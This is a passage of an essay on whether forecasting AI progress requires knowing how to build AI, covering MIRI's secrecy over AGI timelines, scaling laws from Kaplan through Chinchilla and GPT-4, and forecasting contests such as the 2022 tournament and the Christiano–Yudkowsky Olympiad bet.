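Taylor gave a fuller account of her time at MIRI in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops.) She recalled a conference in early 2017 where another attendee joked about a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. MIRI's leaders also came to expect AGI sooner, and the organisation became much more secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask each other about their work, because refusing to answer would reveal that a project was secret. An executive would put people in touch if their projects were similar.

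Taylor doubted that AGI was close. She recalled people trying hard to change her mind and telling her that she endangered the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. Someone discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed. They argued that a real conversation about the subject among "rationalists", the online community around MIRI that tries to reason more accurately, would make AI come sooner. Taylor later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

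In a later comment, Taylor described a second episode. Someone had told her that the pieces needed for AGI were already available. He would not describe a design because he thought sharing one would be dangerous, but he asked her to work one out herself as proof. Taylor concluded that he believed he already had a workable design. She reasoned that an unworkable one would have proved nothing and would have posed little danger if shared.

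If he did have a workable design, his forecast is a very clear example of the requirement claim. But he could hardly have known that the design would work without building it, and many AI designs that looked workable to their inventors have failed. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* criticises a common version of his argument, that researchers have removed the last obstacles and AGI could now arrive at any time. The essay says this sounds like a claim to have had a design that lacked only one part, which somebody has now supplied, and it expresses doubt that many people have ideas they could know to be sufficient.

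A person could also have much weaker grounds for believing that the pieces exist. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading language models. Someone could have guessed then that public ideas were nearly enough for AGI, and been right about some of those ideas, without being able to say how to combine them or what else was needed.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood him in several conversations. For example, she had written that he often described a plan involving advanced nanotechnology as something "we must" carry out. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and that the plan was his best concrete idea at the time, though he had no great confidence in it. He also thought she had misread some of Yudkowsky's tweets. Neither example concerned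 timelines or the request for a design. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his reply, but still disagreed about the tweets. The evidence about these conversations is mostly one person's memory of them several years later.

It is also unclear how much MIRI's timelines depended on secrets. Yudkowsky had hinted at further reasons for expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did, but in 2022 one of his defenders described his view as little more than a hunch, based on an overall impression of the field, that AGI was probably much less than 30 years away. The defender said that Yudkowsky mainly argued that the case for longer timelines was invalid, and that he did not claim to have secret information proving AGI would arrive within ten years.

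### Publishing the date and withholding the reasons

The MIRI employee who replied to Taylor in 2019 defended secrecy with an example. If a forecaster expects AGI soon because technologies X and Y fit together neatly, announcing this makes it more likely that a reader will combine them. For the same reason, the employee thought physicists had been sensible to keep quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. But the employee admitted that other people may already have tried combining X and Y and found that it doesn't work, and a forecaster who tells nobody will never hear about it. The employee therefore considered private discussion much better than none.

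As a compromise, another participant suggested publishing the probabilities and describing in general terms where they came from. A forecaster might write that she gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035, that about half of her confidence comes from technical ideas she won't share, and that the rest comes from the history of other technologies, which she then sets out. Readers could check the historical evidence and decide how far to trust her on the technical ideas. The MIRI employee mostly agreed with this participant's analysis. Yudkowsky's defender later took a similar position, saying that people obviously should not discuss the fastest path to AGI in public but could generally share their predicted dates.

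The compromise prevents much of the leak but leaves any errors in the secret reasoning uncorrected. The participant who proposed it thought a lack of good public discussion was already doing harm. Safety researchers who are wrong about when AGI will arrive may work on the wrong problems. They also waste effort reconstructing one another's arguments, find it harder to coordinate, and look less credible to other AI researchers. This participant was sceptical of any reasoning that had not faced public criticism, and did not think safety researchers were better than other thoughtful AI researchers at predicting how AI would reach human level.

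Withholding the reasons also makes it harder to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. In 2022 Christiano complained that Yudkowsky implied he was better than others at foreseeing AI progress but would state almost no concrete predictions. Christiano recalled that, in discussions inside OpenAI, he had given at least a 25% chance to language models improving with scale as much as they did by GPT-3. He did not expect this to convince anyone else, since he had not published the prediction at the time.

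Taylor thought a forecaster with a dangerous secret still had ways to earn trust. If Alice won't tell Bob her reasons, she can tell Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol can tell Bob how dangerous the reasons are. Frisch and Peierls did something similar when they hid their calculation from the public but gave it to a government that could have other physicists check it. Alice can also argue from history or hypothetical cases without giving technical details. The MIRI employee wondered whether there were enough people who could act as Carol, because people often trust somebody in this field based on a private conversation.

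A reader with no connection to MIRI thought Taylor's standard was unfair to Alice. If Alice can't explain why an idea is dangerous without describing it, she can't safely share the idea or justify her silence, and Bob would be punishing her for knowing more than he does. Taylor replied that Alice could nearly always offer some abstract argument, and that if she refused every option, she deserved to lose credibility. Taylor's answer seems right as a rule for Bob, who would otherwise have to believe anyone who claimed to have a secret, but it doesn't mean that Alice is wrong or that she should publish.

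People also disagreed about which way secrecy distorts the debate. Taylor thought secrecy protected forecasts that were too early, because people who predict quick success tend to get more money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union funded it with €1.3 billion. In the 1980s, some American computer scientists apparently exaggerated the threat from Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build intelligent machines, to get more support from their own government. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

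The MIRI employee suggested a distortion in the opposite direction. People who think AGI is far away can publish all their reasons, but those who think it is close and worry about it may say nothing, which would make AGI look further away in published arguments than people privately believe. Another commenter noted that long timelines were in any case the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019, and listed prominent ones who had said publicly that AGI was a long way off.

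One participant who had worried about hype in 2019 returned to the discussion about six years later, and by then thought that the people promoting AI had been right that others underrated it, whatever their motives. The secret reasons deserve no particular credit for this, since nobody can check what they were and the public arguments for rapid progress supported the same conclusion.

### Inferring a secret from a strategy

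Even a forecaster who publishes no reasons may reveal something by acting on them. The MIRI employee's example was the American Space Shuttle. The official justification was that it would save money, but Soviet analysts could see that it wouldn't. They trusted the American government to behave rationally, so they concluded that the shuttle must have a secret use. The Soviet Union built a copy to be ready when the Americans revealed that use.

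There was no secret use, but the employee argued that if there had been one, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't, even if they would never have thought of it unprompted. An AI organisation that announces a date and says its reasons are too dangerous to publish invites the same question, as the missing physics papers did for Flyorov in 1942. Its choice of work may also reveal something. If an organisation that expects AGI soon suddenly hires specialists in one neglected technique, its rivals have a good idea of where to look.

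The example also shows that such inferences can be badly wrong. The Soviets paid for a space shuttle because they couldn't believe that the Americans had made a poor decision. Rivals of an AI organisation could similarly waste years searching for the secret behind a decision that was only a mistake. A strategy is also an unreliable guide to a forecast, because people often prepare for things they think unlikely. As the MIRI employee pointed out, a person with a 5% chance of having Lyme disease has good reason to act on it. An organisation might devote most of its effort to the possibility of AGI within ten years without thinking that it will probably arrive by then.

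### Whether talk of short timelines sped up AI

After Taylor's 2021 account appeared, a reader asked whether anyone actually believed that rationalists discussing timelines could make AI come sooner. One person replied that they "kind of" did. They thought that talk of short timelines had somewhat influenced research into scaling laws, and that this research had somewhat influenced OpenAI's decision to build much larger models, which sped up progress by a decent amount.

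This person's evidence was mainly social. Many members of the community lived near the leading AI companies and knew people there, and over the years this person had raised their estimate of how many important AI researchers read LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the discussion. That makes influence possible, but this person named no researcher who had begun to study scaling because of a conversation about timelines, and no decision at OpenAI that would have gone differently without one. If each step in the chain only partly influenced the next, the first could have had little effect on the last. Even this person thought that public discussion had probably done more good than harm.

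Others doubted that further discussion could still make a difference in 2021. OpenAI had already released GPT-3, and anyone running an AI company could see what larger models did. One commenter found it hard to imagine a chief executive who had ignored GPT-2 and GPT-3 but would change course after reading one more forum post. The person who thought discussion could make a difference replied that most AI companies still weren't taking scaling seriously, so more of them could start.

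The same commenter separated "timelines are short" from "timelines are short because the path to AGI is such-and-such". Saying only that timelines are short seemed harmless on a forum, though perhaps not in a newspaper article by a famous researcher or politician. Describing the path was riskier, especially if it was obscure, or if it was well known but widely doubted and the writer had new evidence for it. Scaling had been well known but widely doubted, and somebody who argued well for it before GPT-3 would have told companies which existing method to spend money on, even without inventing anything.

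The MIRI employee gave a smaller example from personal experience. In about 2014, the employee thought that a song, converted into a chart of its frequencies over time, is basically an image, so researchers could probably do interesting things with music by applying existing image software to it. The first similar paper the employee knew of came out in 2018. If the employee had posted the idea in 2014, the paper might have come sooner, though not necessarily four years sooner. Posting it might also have changed nothing, because the people with large music libraries had little reason to try it, or because nobody would have acted on a stranger's suggestion.

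### How much harm an idea could do

The two sides in this dispute rarely gave numbers, but it is easy to write down what their disagreement depends on. The expected harm from publishing the reasons for a forecast, measured in months by which AGI comes sooner, is roughly

chance the idea is right × chance it is new to capable readers × months it would save them.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that X and Y fit together, a 25% chance that no capable team has already thought of combining them, and that the idea would save such a team 12 months. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.25 × 12 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. These figures and those in the table are invented. The table shows how much the expected harm can vary even when the months saved stay the same.

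| What the forecaster would publish | Chance it is right | Chance it is new | Months saved | Expected months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known approach that many researchers doubt | 50% | 5% | 12 | 0.3 |
| An outsider's untested idea | 2% | 50% | 12 | 0.12 |
| An insider's idea, supported by unpublished results | 60% | 80% | 12 | 5.8 |

The insider would do nearly 50 times as much harm as the outsider by publishing. The calculation also assumes that capable readers notice the idea and act on it. The alignment researcher who gave the rocket example pointed out that people propose new paths to AGI all the time and nobody listens, but that people would listen to a leading scientist giving a keynote at a major conference. If the chance that anyone acts on the outsider's idea is only 10%, the expected harm falls from about four days to about nine hours.

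The months saved also depend on how soon someone else would have had the idea. If several companies are close to AGI and are trying every promising combination, they will probably combine X and Y soon anyway, and publishing the idea might save them only weeks. A forecaster who is right that AGI is very near may therefore do less damage by explaining why than one who correctly identifies a neglected idea decades ahead. For the same reason, Soares worried more about MIRI's research if AGI was far away.

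Publishing also has benefits, such as letting critics find the mistake if the forecaster is wrong. Suppose that exposing a wrong argument is worth as much as delaying AGI by one month, and that a correct argument has a 50% chance of being new, in which case publishing it would bring AGI 12 months closer. If *p* is the chance that the argument is right, publishing does more good than harm when (1 − *p*) × 1 is greater than *p* × 0.5 × 12, or when *p* is below 1/7 (about 14%). If a correct argument would also help safety researchers plan, and this help is worth as much as a two-month delay, the limit rises to 20%.

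The forecaster has to estimate *p* herself, and people are often too confident in their own ideas. If she thinks her argument has a 60% chance of being right when the true figure is 5%, she will keep it secret, although by this calculation she should publish it. Outsiders then can't tell her that her estimate is too high.

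## Scaling laws: a forecasting formula that is also a training recipe

Outsiders could not test MIRI's forecast because they never saw the reasons for it. AI companies make another kind of forecast, which they can test within months. Before training a large, expensive language model, they train small ones and use the results to predict how well the large one will do.

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model assigns probability *p* to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 1/4 gives an error of about 1.39, and a probability of 1/2 gives about 0.69. Researchers average this error over many tokens.

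To fit a scaling law, researchers train many small models of the same design, varying the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They record each model's final error and look for a simple formula that matches the results. They then use the formula to predict the error of a planned model from its size and the amount of text it will be trained on. This method requires a design that already works, but not an explanation of why the error follows the curve.

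### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, fitted the laws that made the method popular. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that each doubling of the parameters cut the error by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data and training. Changing the network's shape barely affected the error if the number of parameters stayed the same, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules.

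The formulas also implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the 2020 law led the field to train larger and larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Their developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

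Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that developers should double the amount of training text whenever they double the size of the model. They think a technical setting contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most extra compute on size. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on, and the model does best if the adjustments reach their smallest size just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for these adjustments in every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

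They summarised their results in a formula:

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A, B, a and b determine how large these two terms are and how quickly they shrink. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

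Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Gopher therefore needed about 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or 5 × 10²³ operations. For a similar amount of compute, DeepMind could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It called this model Chinchilla. The formula gives these predictions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
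| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error that no model can avoid (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Error from limited size (A/Nᵃ) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited text (B/Dᵇ) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted error (sum before rounding) | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher's extra parameters reduce its error by about 0.03, but training on less text adds about 0.09. The smaller model should therefore do better, giving the correct next token about 6% more probability on a typical prediction. A developer who trusts this forecast knows to train the smaller model.

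DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test a better way to divide compute between parameters and text. It beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of texts and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, a figure Chinchilla passed more than a year early. They had made their estimates before anyone published this way of dividing compute.

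### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a very accurate forecast of this kind. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their errors. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final error on a body of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

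This forecast had no date because OpenAI already had the computers and was predicting what they would produce. Combining such a law with the trend in compute makes it possible to forecast an arrival date. If the compute used for leading models grows fourfold to sixfold a year, it grows ten-thousandfold in five to seven years. Someone with a law that reliable could therefore forecast the error of models several years ahead, provided that companies kept spending and using the same design.

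OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of its compute. OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solved them, so their scores were too low to measure and extrapolate from. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

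The GPT-4 Technical Report contains almost nothing about how to build the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons to withhold the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The forecast graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader can see how steeply the error fell but not how much compute that took.

### Forecasters correct the builders

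In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found a mistake in DeepMind's formula. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a graph that showed each model as a dot, positioned by size and compute and coloured by error. They extracted the positions and colours from the image file and refitted the formula to 240 of these points.

Two problems made DeepMind's published formula suspect. DeepMind had estimated the best balance between parameters and training text in three ways. Two of them supported about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio it used for Chinchilla, but the published formula implied about 70. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them, and it had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged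 the errors instead of adding them, so it stopped before it found the best constants.

The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these values, the predicted error is 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is less than half as large as before, and the best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter.

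So people who had not trained any of the models found a mistake that the models' builders had missed. The mistake had little effect on Chinchilla itself, because DeepMind had used the other methods to choose its size. But anyone who relied on the formula to plan a larger model could have trained it on far too much text for its size.

Developers now often depart from the 20-token rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but that companies also pay each time someone uses a model. They therefore train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than the rule specifies. A forecaster who assumed that companies would follow the rule would get their model sizes wrong even if the formula were perfect.

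### Why predicted error is not predicted capability

People care more about what a language model can do than about its average error. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in error might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as smooth economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. OpenAI found an example in Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a gamble was wise regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on the task as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

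On multiple-choice tests, a model's error can fail to predict its score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%. If it divides the other 70% equally among three wrong answers, each gets about 23% and the model chooses correctly, but if one wrong answer gets 40%, the model chooses that one instead. A scaling law that predicts only the correct answer's probability therefore can't predict whether the model will choose it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability given to wrong answers as the reason these scores are so hard to predict.

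Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On others it jumped suddenly, got worse as error fell, or followed no visible trend. Small changes in a study could also change the result. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend for one set of models but rose and fell for another, partly because the researchers had formatted the questions differently.

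Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) were more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they fitted a curve directly from training compute to test scores, without predicting the error first. In their formula, −ln(score) shrinks as a power of compute. If ten times as much compute halves it, for example, a score of 50% rises to 71% after one tenfold increase and to 84% after a second. They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict scores on 12 tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were wrong by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on a test of school mathematics.

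These results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used a single design, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and popular tests on which their models already did better than chance. Under those conditions, a company can probably forecast its next model's scores quite well. But at the recent growth rate of compute, a 6.7-fold increase takes only 13 to 16 months, which is little time to prepare legislation or a safety programme.

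It is harder still to forecast when AI will be able to run a chemistry laboratory unaided. Small models would score zero on a direct test of this, so there would be no curve to extend. A forecaster could use a test that small models can partly pass, such as answering chemistry questions, but would then have to judge what score means that a model can do the job, and the scaling law doesn't help with that.

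The score also depends on how much compute the model uses to answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested leading models on seven benchmarks and found that all the models improved when given more compute. The gains were large on difficult mathematics and cybersecurity, but much smaller on health questions and software engineering. A forecast of a score is therefore incomplete unless it states how much compute the model may use on each question.

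### Training models to reason

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pre-training with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

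Performance follows a different curve here. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues write it as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of compute, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is now the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. If B = 1, a developer who uses three times M gets three quarters of the possible gain, and nine times M gets nine tenths.

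They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one training run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. That is a twofold extrapolation, whereas the forecast of GPT-4's error was a ten-thousandfold one.

The ceiling depended on the method. When Khatri and colleagues did the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked best early in training had lower ceilings than other methods. An outsider who knew a company's exact compute but not these details could not have used a general law to predict where its model would level off.

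The effect of training also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one model's score rose while the other's fell. Training also often raised the share of problems that a model solved on its first attempt while lowering the share it could solve in 1,024 attempts, so whether a model appears to have improved can depend on how many attempts the forecaster allows. The reliability of curves fitted to predict later performance varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

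This helps explain why older laws can go out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best scores developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, after any further training. The estimates stayed fairly stable on most of its six tests, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising. A mathematics curve fitted to older models would have given predictions that were too low, because developers had found better ways to train models after pre-training.

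### What the forecaster has to know

Scaling laws are strong evidence that forecasting requires knowing how to build, at least when the forecast is about a particular future model. To predict GPT-4's error, OpenAI needed working models built in the same way, not just a description of the design. It also had to make the design predictable. According to the report, this was a large focus of the project, because tuning a model of that size by trial and error is impractical.

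Finding a scaling law also takes practical skill. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how carefully researchers have to tune small models before a law appears. Tuning means choosing a model's settings, such as the size of the adjustments made in training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no law. With 64 they found one, but it extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256. Their smallest models took less than an hour to train on a single processor, so a university could do this, but a forecaster who trained models badly would find no law to extrapolate.

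Forecasters can reuse the builders' results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built scaling laws from about 100 publicly available models without training any themselves. A forecaster may not need a formula either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from the training records of public models to predict how other models would improve. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula, and it also worked on kinds of model missing from its training data. Somebody had to build the public models first, but the forecasters didn't need to know how to build a better one.

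All these methods assume that future models will resemble the ones in the data. In 2020 a forecaster could extend Kaplan's curve by several orders of magnitude without finding out that reinforcement learning would later make models much better at mathematics. Popper's argument applies to advances like this one, which come from methods not reflected in the data.

### What a published curve gives away

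The Chinchilla paper revealed a training recipe as well as a forecast, and the corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much the recipe helped. A model with 47 billion parameters, trained on about 890 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher's predicted error with half the compute. Algorithmic progress, at the pace Cotra underestimated, takes about eight months to halve the compute needed. A company still following the 2020 advice could have gained that much time by reading the paper, though it might soon have found the mistake itself.

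A curve can also help rivals by giving them a reason to invest. Before 2020, a team that wanted millions of dollars for a much larger model had little evidence that the model would work. With a scaling law, the team could show investors how much the error should fall. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that the field built larger models because of Kaplan's law. That is better evidence that forecasts can encourage investment than the recollection, from the dispute about MIRI, that talk of short timelines encouraged scaling research. But GPT-3 came out a few months after the law and showed what a large model could do, so it is hard to separate their effects.

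The 2020 law also led rivals to put too much of their compute into parameters and too little into text for about two years. It may have brought more money into the field while making that money less effective.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows that a company can publish an impressive forecast without revealing how it trained the model. Rivals learned that error was still falling predictably at a scale few of them had reached, which made a large investment look less risky. But OpenAI released GPT-4 at the same time, so the forecast probably added little to what rivals could learn by using the model.

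Publishing a forecasting method may help builders more than publishing any single prediction. Khatri and colleagues, many of whom worked at Meta, used early results to estimate the best performance that methods from several companies could reach, then combined the best choices into a recipe they published. Lourie, Cho and colleagues used small models to study where to put a component that keeps the numbers inside a transformer in a stable range, a question that had once taken the field years to settle. Both teams could reject a poor design before anyone paid to train it at full size.

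## Forecasting contests: do people closer to the work predict better?

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's error because it had already built smaller models in the same way. Few forecasters are in that position, and most AI forecasts are not about one company's next model. If those forecasts also require knowing how to build AI, people who know how should clearly beat people who don't. Forecasting contests can test this because both groups answer the same questions before anyone knows the results.

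### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the company Good Judgment awards that title for accuracy on geopolitical questions, so people can earn it without knowing anything about AI.

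*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters about long-run dangers, especially from AI. Participants spent four months trying to persuade one another, but neither group's views changed much. Whatever the specialists knew about AI, they couldn't explain it in a way that convinced the superforecasters.

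By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
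| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The specialists did better on all four questions. The questions were far from independent, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four results. If the results amount to a single event, someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favour the specialists by about 3 to 1. If the questions had been independent, the four ratios could be multiplied together, giving odds of about 65 to 1. Even the specialists thought each outcome was less likely than not.

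Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or another that assumed nothing would change. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

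Specialists may have done better on AI simply because people who specialise in a technology expect faster progress in it than other people do. That tendency has little to do with knowing how to build the technology, and it would also explain why specialists did worse than superforecasters on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

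### Eight per cent against sixteen

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disagreed about the Olympiad in November 2021. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the terms of their bet. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano had raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, while Yudkowsky had spent less time on his.

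In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's result (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed it.

Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit each of them should get. Yudkowsky had put twice as high a probability on an AI winning gold, so a gold gave him one bit, meaning one doubling of the odds in his favour. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, even when one forecaster's probability is double the other's.

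It isn't obvious whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was closer to the work. Christiano had helped train language models at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky had not worked at a company like that. But Christiano described the question as a test of his intuition "about a field I haven't ever worked in". One reader thought that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would have taken his side.

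Some forecasters were roughly right that AI would win a medal but wrong about how. In 2022 a former Olympiad medallist, who had since served on another contest's jury, argued that existing algebra programs could probably solve most of the geometry problems, and that dedicated solvers could handle other types. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave a 70% chance of gold to AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in a language computers can check. His forecast, which readers discuss in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), depended mostly on a favourable set of problems. The models that reached gold were more general and wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

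Luck also affected the result. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one of those five had been harder, both companies might have missed gold, and Yudkowsky's 16% would then have looked slightly worse than Christiano's 8%, even though the models were just as good.

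Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's IMO effort, had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021, as a doctoral student, he predicted that the best score on MATH would be 30% by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. AI passed that score in 2022. His colleague Noam Brown, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), wrote that Wei had pursued "a research idea few believed in". Wei's error counts against trusting AI researchers in general to predict AI, but it counts less against the claim that forecasting a capability requires knowing how to build it, because in 2021 he didn't yet know how to build the system that later won gold.

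### Steinhardt's contest

Wei's adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had asked him to make his forecast. In August 2021 Steinhardt also launched a public contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best scores as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

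The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters were closer on video recognition, where they expected 73.0% and the best system scored 75.3%. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures, where they expected 70.4% and the best score was 66.6%.

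Google's Minerva model set the MATH record, and Google published the result on the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better, even though the state of AI would have been the same.

The prizes were small, and Hypermind's software stopped people from entering very wide ranges, so the contest itself may have caused some of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one in four chance of a higher score in 2026.

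Steinhardt, who knew far more about machine learning than most of the Hypermind participants, had expected even less progress than they had. He found their prediction of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high when he first saw it. At least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were far beyond what models could do. In the first year, outsiders seem to have forecast better than at least one insider, though he had not written down exact numbers.

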